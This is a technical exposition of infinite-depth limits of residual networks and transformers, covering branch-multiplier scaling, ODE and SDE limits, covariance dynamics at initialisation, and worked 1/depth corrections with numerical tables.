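# Infinite-depth limits of residual networks and their 1/depth corrections

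## Residual networks, limits in depth and controlled approximations

A residual network is a neural network that passes a vector through many layers, each of which adds something to the vector instead of replacing it. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design for image recognition in 2015, when the deepest networks anyone could train had about 20 or 30 layers, and it soon made it possible to train networks with hundreds. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have the same structure. If a residual network has a great many layers and each adds only a little, the vector changes almost continuously from input to output, and a differential equation, called the network's infinite-depth limit, describes its path. A real network has finitely many layers, so it deviates from this limit. In good cases, the largest part of the deviation is proportional to 1/depth, and one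 can calculate it.

Researchers take such limits for the same reason physicists do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and which still describes a real volume of gas well. Nobody can follow hundreds of billions of weights one at a time. A limit may replace them with a few equations, but it introduces an error that researchers then have to estimate.

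### The residual recursion

A residual network computes its output by repeating one rule for l = 1, 2, ..., L:

h_l = h_(l−1) + β F(h_(l−1); W_l)

Here h_l is the residual stream after block l, a vector whose length D is the embedding dimension. F is the block, W_l holds its weights, and the branch multiplier β scales the block's output before the addition. The depth L is the number of blocks. One matrix maps the input to h_0, and another maps h_L to the network's output. The final state h_L is h_0 plus β times the sum of all L block outputs, each of which depends on the outputs of all earlier blocks.

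The simplest block with an inside is a two-layer perceptron with M neurons. Neuron j takes the inner product of a weight vector u_j with the stream, applies a fixed nonlinear function ρ, and writes the result back into the stream along a second weight vector v_j. In the normalisation that Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, use, the block is an average over its neurons:

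F(h; W) = (1/M) Σ_j v_j ρ(u_j · h)

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) treats more general blocks of hidden width M, where each of the M units has its own weights and may be a neuron, an attention head or another function of the residual stream.

A transformer follows the same recursion. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one stream vector of length D for each. For each token, an attention block gathers information from the vectors of the tokens before it, giving more weight to those that match. A perceptron block then works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the same stream. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, write the transformer in this form, with a branch multiplier of L^(−α) and α between 0.5 and 1. Each block first rescales its input to a standard size (layer normalisation), but this happens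 inside F, so it does not change the recursion.

Two details of counting cause confusion. First, practitioners call one attention block plus one perceptron block a layer, so Meta's LLaMA-405B has 126 layers but 252 blocks, and 1/L is about 0.004 if L counts blocks. Second, M differs between the two kinds of block. Dey and colleagues (who write N for D) use attention heads of size 64 and 4D neurons, so at D = 1,024 an attention block has 16 units and a perceptron block has 4,096.

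Before training, the weights are random. The programmer draws each one independently from a distribution with mean zero, usually a Gaussian, and every block gets its own fresh draw. Gradient descent then changes them. At each step it computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

W ← W − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

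The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and k counts the steps. At k = 0, the weights of different blocks are exactly independent. After one step they are no longer independent, because each block's update depends on how all the other blocks transformed the same data.

### Layers as steps in time

To compare networks of different depth, we label block l by its layer time s = l/L, which runs from 0 to 1 for any number of blocks L. As L → ∞, s becomes continuous and the residual stream becomes a curve h(s).

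An ordinary differential equation, or ODE, fixes such a curve by giving its rate of change at every point, dh/ds = f(h, s), together with a starting value h(0). Most ODEs have no solution in closed form. Euler's method approximates the solution by holding the rate constant over a short step of length 1/L:

h(s + 1/L) ≈ h(s) + (1/L) f(h(s), s)

This is the residual recursion with β = 1/L. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) used the differential equation itself as the model, with a neural network defining f and a numerical solver choosing the number of steps. On handwritten digits, replacing six residual blocks with a solver gave an error rate of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for the residual network, and used about a third of the parameters.

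The equation dh/ds = h with h(0) = 1 shows how the error of Euler's method behaves. Its exact solution at s = 1 is e ≈ 2.71828. Each Euler step multiplies h by 1 + 1/L, so L steps give (1 + 1/L)^L.

| Steps L | Euler's value | Error | Error left after adding back e/(2L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.59374 | −0.12454 | +0.01137 |
| 20 | 2.65330 | −0.06498 | +0.00297 |
| 40 | 2.68506 | −0.03322 | +0.00076 |
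| 80 | 2.70148 | −0.01680 | +0.00019 |

Doubling the number of steps L very nearly halves the discretisation error. Each step ignores the bending of the curve, which introduces an error of order 1/L², and over L steps these errors add up to order 1/L.

Euler's method evaluates a single function f that changes smoothly with s. To be read as Euler's method, a residual network therefore needs blocks that vary smoothly with depth as well as the factor 1/L. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the distance between a residual network's path and the solution of the corresponding ODE, and this bound does not go to zero with depth when the blocks fail to vary smoothly. They fail to do so in a freshly initialised network, for example, because neighbouring blocks are unrelated. A limit may still exist if the random parts of many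 independent blocks cancel and leave a predictable drift, which depends on β.

The mathematics of noise that does not cancel starts from Brownian motion. Toss a coin L times and move up or down by 1/√L at each toss. Each move has variance 1/L, so the final position has variance 1 for every L, and as L grows the zigzag approaches a continuous random curve B(s). That curve is Brownian motion. Its changes over separate intervals are independent and Gaussian, with variance equal to the length of the interval. With moves of 1/L the outcome is different: the final standard deviation is 1/√L, only 0.1 after a hundred tosses, and in the limit nothing random remains. A stochastic differential equation, or SDE, adds Brownian noise to an ODE:

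dh = a(h) ds + b(h) dB

To simulate an SDE, one repeats h ← h + a(h)/L + b(h) ξ/√L, drawing a new standard Gaussian number ξ each time. Each run gives a different curve, so an SDE is used to predict averages, variances and probabilities. Both kinds of limit occur in residual networks. According to Simon and colleagues' summary of the literature, the stream changes smoothly with depth when the multiplier is 1/L and diffuses when it is 1/√L.

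### What makes an approximation controlled

Let Q_L be some number of interest in a network of depth L, for instance the average squared length of the stream at the output, or the loss after k steps of training. A limit with corrections is a statement of the form

Q_L = Q_∞ + c/L + smaller terms

where neither Q_∞ nor c depends on L. In the Euler example Q_∞ is e and c is −e/2, or about −1.36. One can find c without running Euler's method at all, by expanding the logarithm of (1 + 1/L)^L, which is L ln(1 + 1/L) = 1 − 1/(2L) + .... Knowing c is worth a good deal. It gives the depth at which the limit alone is accurate to 1% (about 50 steps here), and adding it improves the estimate, as the last column of the table shows: what remains falls by a factor of about four at each doubling.

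In a random network, Q_L may vary from one draw of the weights to another, and an expansion of its average in 1/L does not capture this variation. The variation is sampling error and shrinks at its own rate, which Chizat finds depends on the product LM rather than on L alone.

An approximation is controlled if it has a known small parameter, a computable next term, and a bound on the remainder. For Euler's method applied to dh/ds = h, the small parameter is 1/L, the next term is −e/(2L), and the remainder is positive and at most 1.25/L². An approximation can be controlled even if the full series of corrections diverges. *Asymptotic expansion*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, describes formal power series that may diverge but still give a controlled approximation wherever they are cut off. But the terms of a divergent series may shrink at first and grow later, so the parameter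 must be small enough for the number of terms kept.

Much useful reasoning about complicated systems lacks this kind of control. The standard example is treating two quantities as independent because we know of no connection between them, which means replacing E[XY] with E[X]E[Y]. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses this presumption and illustrates it with prime numbers. A number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs, and the known correlations raise this by only about 30%. The same argument gives the same count for x and x + 1, with no sign in the calculation that it is less reliable there. But one of those two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

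Christiano and colleagues wrote at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on predicting what a neural network will do from its weights. They argue that such estimates are often right and far easier to get than proofs. ARC's more recent overview of its research uses "heuristic" to mean a quantitative approximation that need not have a rigorous justification, and its standard example is presumed independence.

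Suppose 100 blocks each contribute a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 to one coordinate of the stream, with a multiplier of 1/√100 = 0.1. If the contributions are independent, their scaled sum has variance 1. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, the variance is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, about twice the estimate that assumes independence. With 1,000 blocks, a multiplier of 1/√1,000 and the same correlation, it is about 11. Correlations that are hard to detect between any two blocks can therefore dominate the total variance, and in this example the independence approximation gets worse with depth.

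A controlled argument can still use independence. Chizat's proof relies on the network's units becoming asymptotically independent as the network grows, and staying so through a fixed number of training steps. But he derives this independence from the random initialisation and bounds the resulting error. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a similar kind of result with width in place of depth. It treats perceptrons with many layers and no residual stream, and estimates their average output over Gaussian inputs without running them. At fixed depth and large width n, the algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same mean squared error. It starts from Gaussian approximations to the neurons' activity and tracks the lowest-order departures from them. The guarantee covers only random weights, and training can make particular higher-order departures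 much more important.

### Scaling rules and the reuse of settings

To isolate the effects of depth, we first need a rule for scaling with width. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, scales the initial weights and learning rates with width so that the network's features, the values its units compute, change during training by an amount that does not depend on width. In the version that Dey and colleagues use, a transformer twice as wide has half the learning rate and half the initial weight variance in its hidden matrices, and its output is divided by two. Other scalings can leave the features fixed at their random initial values as the width grows, so that training changes only how the network combines them.

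The practical benefit is hyperparameter transfer. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that the programmer chooses and training does not change. Searching for good values on a very large model takes too much compute, so engineers tune a small model and reuse its settings on the large one. Under μP this works well across width. Simon and colleagues caution that the theory concerns infinite width, while the usefulness of transfer depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width grows. Transfer across depth also needs a rule for β, and researchers have disagreed about whether any rule achieves it.

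### Two questions about depth

Most of this work rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer simulation of a fluid approximates a continuous flow. Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. Simon and colleagues accept that it would fail if finite size had some general benefit that could not be achieved any other way.

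For depth, the hypothesis depends on how fast a finite residual network approaches its limit, both at initialisation and after k steps of training, and on whether real transformers are close enough to that limit for it to predict their behaviour. Real transformers have about a hundred layers and train for far more than the fixed number of steps in the theorems.

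## How the branch multiplier decides what happens as depth grows

The branch multiplier usually shrinks as a power of the depth, β = L^(−a). If the exponent a is too small, the residual stream explodes as blocks are added. If it is large enough, an untrained network passes its input through almost unchanged. The boundary depends on how similar the outputs of different blocks are, because independent random vectors partly cancel when added and similar ones do not.

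### The size of the stream in a random network

Take a network with random weights and write F_l for the output of block l. Squaring the residual recursion gives

‖h_l‖² = ‖h_(l−1)‖² + 2β h_(l−1)·F_l + β²‖F_l‖²

The weights of block l have mean zero and are independent of the stream that enters it, so for a block that ends in a random matrix the middle term averages to zero. Suppose also that F_l has on average the same squared length as the incoming stream. Then each block multiplies the expected squared length by 1 + β², and after L blocks

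E‖h_L‖² = (1 + L^(−2a))^L ‖h_0‖²

With no multiplier (a = 0) the squared length doubles at every block. The table gives the total growth factor for other exponents.

| Exponent a | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13,781 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.5 | 2.705 | 2.717 | 2.718 |
| 0.75 | 1.105 | 1.032 | 1.010 |
| 1 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.0001 |

When a is below 1/2, the growth is roughly exp(L^(1−2a)), which no fixed width or starting size can offset. When a is above 1/2, the increase is about L^(1−2a), which goes to zero. When a is exactly 1/2, the factor is (1 + 1/L)^L, as in the Euler example, and it tends to e with an error of order 1/L. The next section works out this error for actual blocks.

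A few very large streams could dominate an average. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, ruled this out by bounding the size of a typical stream. Their blocks end in a matrix of independent mean-zero weights, and the part before that matrix keeps between half and all of the stream's squared length on average. Under these assumptions, the relative change ‖h_L − h_0‖/‖h_0‖ goes to infinity in probability for a below 1/2 and to zero for a above 1/2. At 1/2 it stays random, with a size that does not depend on depth. If the block uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the part before the matrix keeps exactly half of the squared length on average. At a = 1/2, the stream's expected squared length then grows by a factor of e^(1/2), which corresponds to a length ratio of about 1.28. In 10,000 random networks with 1,000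 blocks and D = 100, the middle half of the ratios lay between 1.21 and 1.34.

Gradients follow the same rule as they travel backward through the network, and a network with exploding gradients cannot train. The proof is harder for gradients because the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, so the two are not independent. Earlier analyses often assumed independence. Marion and colleagues avoided this assumption by tracking how a small random change in the input travels forward through the network, which gives the same information as the backward pass. Their result for the explosive case therefore holds only on average.

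The threshold at 1/2 is sharp. *Stabilize Deep ResNet with A Sharp Scaling Factor τ* (2019) shows that the output very probably explodes if the multiplier is L^(−1/2+c) or more, for a positive constant c. It also proves that gradient descent converges for very wide networks when the multiplier is smaller than 1/√L by only a logarithmic factor in the width. Earlier proofs needed a multiplier close to 1/L. *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) calculates that the best multiplier for passing a signal through a random network is 1/√L times a factor that depends only weakly on other settings, such as the variance of the weights. This weak dependence may be why the 1/√L rule works for so many architectures.

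### Independent and aligned contributions

The exponent is 1/2 because independent contributions partly cancel. Like the steps of a random walk, L of them add up to order √L, so a multiplier of 1/√L keeps their sum finite as L grows. Contributions that point in the same direction add up to order L, so they need a multiplier of 1/L.

Blocks with independent weights can still produce aligned outputs. Suppose each block multiplies the stream by a random matrix and then applies ReLU (the post-activation design; the pre-activation design applies ReLU first). Every output is then zero or positive, so the blocks all push each coordinate upwards. If r is the root-mean-square size of the stream's coordinates, the average push before the multiplier is applied is r/√(2π), or about 0.4r. Since r is never smaller than the average coordinate, a multiplier of 1/√L makes the expected average coordinate grow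 by a factor of at least 1 + 0.4/√L per block. This lower bound compounds to about 50 over 100 blocks and about 280,000 over 1,000 blocks.

Proposition 3.1 of *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) is a result of this kind. For ReLU, it bounds the expected value of every coordinate from below by a constant times (1 + 0.4/√(LD))^L. This grows like exp(0.4√(L/D)), so as printed the bound becomes large only once the depth L is well above the embedding dimension D. It still shows that a 1/√L multiplier does not make every residual network stable. One remedy is to put the random matrix last in each block, so that the outputs have random signs. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ReLU last but subtracts from each block's output its average over the coordinates. Transformer blocks end in a matrix, so they do not have this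 problem at initialisation.

Training creates alignment even where there was none. The simplest case has a stream of one number and blocks that multiply it by a weight w_l, so that h_L is h_0 times the product of all the factors (1 + βw_l). The derivative of h_L with respect to w_l is βh_L/(1 + βw_l). For small β this is close to βh_L in every block, whatever the random weights happen to be. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to h_L, a step of gradient descent changes each weight by about −ηgβh_L, and the L effects on the output have the same sign:

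change in h_L ≈ L × βh_L × (−ηgβh_L) = −ηgLβ²h_L²

With β = 1/√L and a fixed learning rate, the total change that the blocks' updates make to the residual stream does not depend on depth, and each block supplies 1/L of it. With β = 1/L, the learning rate must grow in proportion to L to give the same total. Each block's update therefore has to contribute order 1/L to the stream under either multiplier, although each block's initial random contribution is √L times larger with β = 1/√L.

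Most transformers are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Each weight therefore moves by about η per step, however small its gradient is. The total change is then of order Lβη. To keep it from depending on depth, the learning rate should be proportional to 1/√L under a 1/√L multiplier and constant under a 1/L multiplier.

Yang and colleagues give a general condition for blocks with a single weight matrix. Suppose the multiplier is L^(−a) and each training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to L^(−γ). Then a network that is stable at initialisation stays stable in training and learns something in the limit exactly when a + γ = 1. Stability at initialisation requires a ≥ 1/2. If a is above 1, γ is negative, so the weight changes grow with depth and the inputs to the nonlinear functions blow up. This leaves exponents between 1/2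 and 1, the range that Dey and colleagues consider for transformers. The argument takes the width to infinity before the depth, and the proofs are complete only for linear networks. It also does not settle which exponent in the range is best. Yang and colleagues favour 1/2 because it allows neighbouring layers to differ most, but 1 suits blocks with two layers better, because with a multiplier of 1/√L training barely changes what happens inside each block.

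### Why smooth weights give an ODE and independent weights an SDE

The same counting explains the two kinds of limit. A short stretch of layer time ds contains L ds blocks. If the weights vary smoothly, the updates from these blocks are aligned, and with a multiplier of 1/L they together move the stream by f ds, as in Euler's method.

If the weights are independent with mean zero, the outputs of the L ds blocks in a short stretch of depth ds add up to size √(L ds). A multiplier of 1/√L turns this into √ds, the size of a Brownian increment, and the limit is an SDE. Since √ds is much larger than ds when ds is small, the path has no well-defined speed at any point.

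For Gaussian weights the correspondence is exact at every depth. Marion and colleagues consider blocks V_l σ(h), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the entries of the matrix V_l have variance 2/D. Divided by √L, each entry has the same distribution as √(2/D) times the change of a Brownian motion over a time 1/L. The network is therefore the standard numerical scheme for the SDE

dh = √(2/D) dB σ(h)

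where B is a D × D matrix of independent Brownian motions. If the network and the SDE use the same noise, the expected distance between their paths is at most c/√L. With smooth weights and a 1/L multiplier, the distance from the ODE is at most c/L.

Smooth weights also move the boundary between explosion and no change from a = 1/2 to a = 1. For a above 1 the stream does not move in the limit, and for a below 1 it can explode, although the paper proves the explosion only for linear blocks. The paper also tests intermediate cases by drawing the weights from fractional Brownian motion, a random process with an adjustable correlation between successive changes. The Hurst index H sets this correlation. The changes are independent at H = 1/2 and become identical as H approaches 1. In networks with 1,000 blocks and D = 40, the boundary lay close to a = H throughout this range. This fits the counting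 argument, since L positively correlated changes of unit size add up to about L^H. For H below 1/2, where successive changes are negatively correlated, the boundary stayed at 1/2.

Marion and colleagues concluded from these results that 1/√L is the only useful multiplier for independent weights, because with 1/L the network starts as the identity map, but this reasoning concerns the untrained network. Chizat shows that independent weights with a 1/L multiplier also give an ODE in the limit. The random parts of the blocks average out, and the drift is the mean of the block over its random units. For most standard blocks this mean is zero before training, so the limiting equation is initially dh/ds = 0. Gradient updates are aligned, so they supply a drift after the first step. If the block is a random matrix followed by ReLU, its mean is positive, which makes the network explode under 1/√L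 but gives an ordinary drift from the start under 1/L.

Marion and colleagues' experiments suggest that a near-identity start does little harm. They trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with many combinations of exponent and weight correlation. Networks with exponents well below the boundary failed to learn. Networks with exponents above the boundary did about as well as networks at it, with perhaps a small loss on CIFAR-10. They tuned the learning rate separately for each combination, which matters because a smaller multiplier also shrinks the gradients.

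### What training does to the weights

The ODE picture became popular before anyone had checked it on trained networks. Chen and colleagues used one function with one set of parameters at all layer times, so smoothness was built in. Among other benefits, one can recompute the stream backwards from the output instead of storing it, so training memory does not grow with depth. But in an ordinary residual network each block has its own weights, and nothing forces neighbouring blocks to be similar.

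Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, trained networks of many depths, up to 10,321 blocks, and measured how the weights and multipliers changed with L. They made the multipliers trainable and added no penalty that would favour smooth weights. They then separated the trained weights into a smooth trend across layers and a remaining noise part. What they found depended on the architecture:

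- With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the multiplier shrank like L^(−0.7) and the weights like L^(−0.3) on artificial data or L^(−0.2) on digits. The weights followed a smooth curve through the layers, and the noise was negligible.
- With ReLU, the product of multiplier and weights had a trend that shrank like L^(−0.8) or L^(−0.9), plus noise resembling the changes of a random walk. Removing the noise raised the training loss about tenfold on the artificial data.
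- In convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with 8 to 121 blocks, the weights hardly shrank at all. A few large ones seemed to dominate, which fits neither an ODE nor an SDE.

In the tanh networks the two exponents add up to about 1, so each block contributes roughly 1/L, as the alignment argument requires. Since the weights shrink with depth, the inputs to tanh approach zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. The limiting equation, dh/ds = A(s)h + b(s), is therefore linear in h, unlike the one Chen and colleagues had in mind. For the ReLU networks, Cohen and colleagues propose an SDE, but their theorem requires a smooth activation function and so does not cover ReLU. The convolutional result comes from a much narrower range of depths than the others.

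Cohen's three co-authors continued this work in *Convergence and Implicit Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (2022), with depths from 8 to 1,024. When they made the multiplier trainable and started it at 1/√L, it kept that scaling throughout training. When they fixed it at L^(−a), the trained blocks' contributions scaled roughly like L^(−2a), whatever the initial size of the weights. The one-number example explains the factor of two, because the multiplier enters once through the gradient and again when the block's output is added to the stream. At a = 1/2 the contribution is again 1/L. Marion and colleagues' review of earlier work cites similar evidence from Bachlechner and colleagues, who let each layer of a transformer learn its own multiplier and found values of about 1/L at the end of training.

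A network that starts with an ODE structure can keep it through training. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a 1/L multiplier, a smooth activation function and initial weights that are a smooth function of layer time. In the paper's main example, all blocks start with the same random inner matrix and an outer matrix of zeros. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, sped up by a factor of L inside the blocks to keep the updates from vanishing. Neighbouring blocks receive almost the same stream and gradient, so their weights receive almost the same updates. Up to any fixed training time T, neighbouring weight matrices differ by at most K/L, for a constant K, and the network at each of these times converges to an ODE as L grows.

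In the proof, the constant K grows exponentially with the training time T. In experiments, the differences did fall like 1/L, and they grew much more slowly with T than the bound allows. For unlimited training time, the theorem needs further conditions, including a hidden width at least proportional to the number of training examples. Under these conditions, the loss goes to zero and the limiting ODE fits every example.

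The argument fails at its first step if the initial weights are independent. Neighbouring layers may still receive similar updates, but their initial weights are not similar. Marion and colleagues compared the two kinds of initialization on CIFAR-10, using convolutional blocks with a 1/L multiplier, and judged from plots whether the trained weights were smooth. GELU in the table is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

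| Activation | Initial weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Same in all blocks | 56.5% | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (linear) | Independent | 56.1% | 59.6% | No |
| GELU | Same in all blocks | 80.5% | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 89.8% | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in all blocks | 97.4% | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 98.4% | 88.4% | No |

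With GELU, the smooth network did worse on the training data as well as the test data, so it had trouble fitting the examples, not just generalising from them. With ReLU, the weights lost their smoothness even when they started smooth, and the researchers prove this in a simple case. Practitioners start from independent weights, so a limit meant to describe their networks has to allow for such weights. This rules out the smooth-weight ODE but not Chizat's averaged one.

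### Normalisation as a hidden multiplier

Many successful residual networks have no explicit multiplier and instead use normalisation layers, which change the size of each block's output relative to the stream. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one over a batch of examples. De and Smith (2020) found in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* that, at initialisation, this shrinks the blocks' outputs relative to the stream by a factor of order √L. They also trained deep networks without normalisation by choosing initial weights that reproduce this effect.

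Transformers mostly use pre-normalised blocks, which rescale the stream to a standard size before reading it. A block's output then has the same average squared length q however large the stream has become. At initialisation the outputs are roughly independent, so their squared lengths add:

E‖h_l‖² ≈ ‖h_0‖² + ql

The growth is linear in the layer index l, whereas it would be exponential without normalisation. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derives this linear growth for the pre-normalised transformer. The stream's expected size stays constant in the original design, which normalises the stream after each addition. The paper also finds that the final normalisation of a pre-normalised network divides the gradients of all parameters by about √L.

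Once l is large, block l adds a vector of length √q to a stream of length √(ql), a relative change of 1/√l. The changes are independent, so their squares add, and the total squared relative change between blocks l₁ and l₂ is the sum of 1/l over that range, or about ln(l₂/l₁). The cosine of the angle between the stream at l₁ and at l₂ is about √(l₁/l₂). This depends only on the ratio l₂/l₁, so the stream turns as far from block 10 to block 100 as it does from block 100 to block 1,000. The natural time variable for such a network is therefore ln l rather than l/L. It reaches about ln L at the output, so adding blocks extends the path instead of dividing a fixed path into finer steps.

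With a 1/√L multiplier, the squared size of the stream at layer time s is ‖h_0‖² + qs, so the clock again has a fixed endpoint, ln(1 + q/‖h_0‖²), at every depth. Pre-normalised blocks respond only to the direction of the stream, so dividing the whole stream by √L leaves their outputs unchanged. A network without a multiplier is therefore equivalent to one with a 1/√L multiplier and an initial vector of h_0/√L, which means that the input's direct share of the stream vanishes as depth grows.

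The difference seems to matter in practice. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, trained on a small version of the ImageNet photo dataset. Extra depth stopped helping pre-normalised models without the multiplier once they were already deep, while models with a 1/√L multiplier improved more consistently.

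GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model with pre-normalised blocks, instead controls the accumulation by dividing the initial output weights of its residual layers by √N, where N is the number of those layers. In a random network this has exactly the same effect as a 1/√L multiplier, because scaling a matrix scales its output by the same factor. The two methods differ during training because Adam moves each weight by about η regardless of its initial size. Under GPT-2's rule, an update to an output matrix therefore enters the stream at full strength, and L aligned updates add up to order Lη. A 1/√L multiplier also scales down the updates, which reduces their total to order √L η. To keep the total change independent of depth, the learning rate for the output matrices would have to fall like 1/L under GPT-2's rule, but only like 1/√L with the multiplier.

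## The diffusion limit at initialisation and its first 1/depth correction

The weights of an untrained network are independent, so one can calculate the infinite-depth limit, the size of the first 1/L correction and the remaining error without assumptions about data or learning. With a 1/√L multiplier, a finite network has both a random part and a discretisation error, which depend differently on depth and width.

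### Weight matrices as steps of a Brownian motion

Take blocks with one weight matrix each,

h_l = h_(l−1) + (1/√L) W_l φ(h_(l−1))

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate, and the entries of W_l are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/D. As with the blocks that Marion and colleagues studied, we can take the weights from the successive changes of a D × D matrix M(s) of independent Brownian motions, here each divided by √D:

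W_l/√L = M(l/L) − M((l−1)/L)

*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) uses this construction for linear networks, but it works for any φ. With it, the network is Euler's method applied to the SDE dh = dM φ(h).

The equation becomes simpler because a Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction. If x is a fixed vector, the coordinates of W_l x are independent Gaussians with variance ‖x‖²/D, whichever way x points. For a single input, only the length of φ(h) matters. Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, accordingly writes the limit at fixed width as

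dh = (‖φ(h)‖/√D) dB

where B is a vector of D independent Brownian motions. All coordinates share the factor ‖φ(h)‖/√D, which is itself random, so they are not independent of each other.

At small widths the outcome depends heavily on φ. With D = 1 and ReLU, a stream that starts at a positive value h_0 ends at h_0 exp(B(1) − 1/2), which has a log-normal distribution (its logarithm is Gaussian). A stream that starts at a negative value never moves, because ReLU returns zero. In wider ReLU networks the stream freezes only if all D coordinates are zero or negative. Hayou proves that in the infinite-depth limit this happens only to networks that start that way, which are a fraction 2^(−D) of all networks. At finite depth, a single step can also carry the last positive coordinate below zero, but this becomes less likely as blocks are added.

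As the width grows, the average of φ(h)² over the D coordinates settles at its expected value. The shared factor is then no longer random, and each coordinate H follows its own copy of the equation

dH = σ_s dB, with σ_s² = E[φ(H_s)²]

which is the form that Yao and colleagues use. The noise at layer time s depends on the distribution of the solution at s, which looks circular but is easy to resolve. If H starts as a Gaussian with mean zero, it stays one, since it only ever receives independent Gaussian changes of non-random size. We therefore need only its variance v, which obeys an ordinary differential equation:

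dv/ds = E[φ(√v g)²], where g is a standard Gaussian

For φ(x) = x the right side is v, so the variance grows by a factor of e from input to output. For ReLU it is v/2, which gives the factor of e^(1/2) from the previous section. For tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, the right side is below 1, so the variance rises by less than 1 over the whole network.

Gradients follow a similar diffusion from the output back to the input. If G is the suitably scaled derivative of the output with respect to one coordinate of the stream, Yao and colleagues find that dG = φ′(H) √E[G²] dB̃ in the limit, where B̃ is a Brownian motion independent of the one in the forward equation. The two are independent even though the backward pass uses the transposes of the same weight matrices, because the forward pass depends on W_l only through its effect on a single vector, φ(h_(l−1)), and the matrix remains random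 in the other D − 1 directions. Replacing the backward matrices with independent copies changes the distribution of a gradient coordinate by a squared distance of at most order 1/D, with a constant that does not depend on depth.

### How the covariance of two inputs evolves

The variance describes one input at a time. To see whether the network keeps different inputs apart, we need the covariance of their streams, q(a,b) = h(a)·h(b)/D. Both inputs pass through the same weight matrices, so their random changes are correlated. When we multiply the two recursions together, the terms with a single factor of W_l average to zero and the term with two factors adds φ(h(a))·φ(h(b))/(LD). At infinite width this gives

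dq(a,b)/ds = E[φ(H_s(a)) φ(H_s(b))]

where H_s(a) and H_s(b) are jointly Gaussian with covariance q(a,b) and variances q(a,a) and q(b,b). The stream follows a random path, but its covariances follow an ODE.

For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, which Hayou and Yang (2023), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, use to describe the covariance in the limit. It is simplest in terms of the correlation c, the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

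dc/ds = (1/2π) (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c)

The right side is positive whenever c is below 1, so any two inputs become slightly more alike as they pass through the network. Two inputs that start at right angles (c = 0) reach the output with a correlation of about 0.141. In a plain ReLU network, where each layer replaces the vector instead of adding to it, the correlation tends to 1 as layers are added, so a very deep network gives nearly the same output direction for every input.

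At infinite width and finite depth, the covariances follow exactly Euler's method with L steps for this ODE. This makes the 1/L correction computable for nonlinear networks too. Write F for the right side of the equations for q(a,a), q(b,b) and q(a,b) taken together. One Euler step misses half the second derivative of q times 1/L², and later steps pass this error on. If the covariances at depth L are q + δ/L plus smaller terms, then

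dδ/ds = F′(q) δ − ½ d²q/ds², with δ(0) = 0

For two inputs at right angles in a ReLU network, the solution gives an output correlation of about 0.141 − 0.048/L. With only four blocks, the formula gives 0.129 and the exact recursion gives 0.130. The kink in ReLU causes no problem here because averaging over a Gaussian smooths it out.

### The linear network in full

With φ(x) = x, the correction is available in closed form, and the following arithmetic can serve as a worked example. Let q be the mean squared coordinate of a fixed starting vector and Q_L the same quantity at the output, averaged over random weights. The earlier formula for the growth of a random network's stream, with a = 1/2, gives

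Q_L = q(1 + 1/L)^L

Zhang and Hayou obtain the same expression, which holds at every width, including D = 1. It is the product from the Euler example, and carrying that expansion one term further gives

Q_L = qe (1 − 1/(2L) + 11/(24L²) − ...)

The table compares the exact relative deviation from the limit Q_∞ = qe with what the series predicts.

| Depth L | Exact (Q_L − Q_∞)/Q_∞ | First-order prediction, −1/(2L) | With the 1/L² term |
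|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −3.87% | −4.17% | −3.85% |
| 24 | −2.01% | −2.08% | −2.00% |
| 48 | −1.02% | −1.04% | −1.02% |
| 96 | −0.516% | −0.521% | −0.516% |

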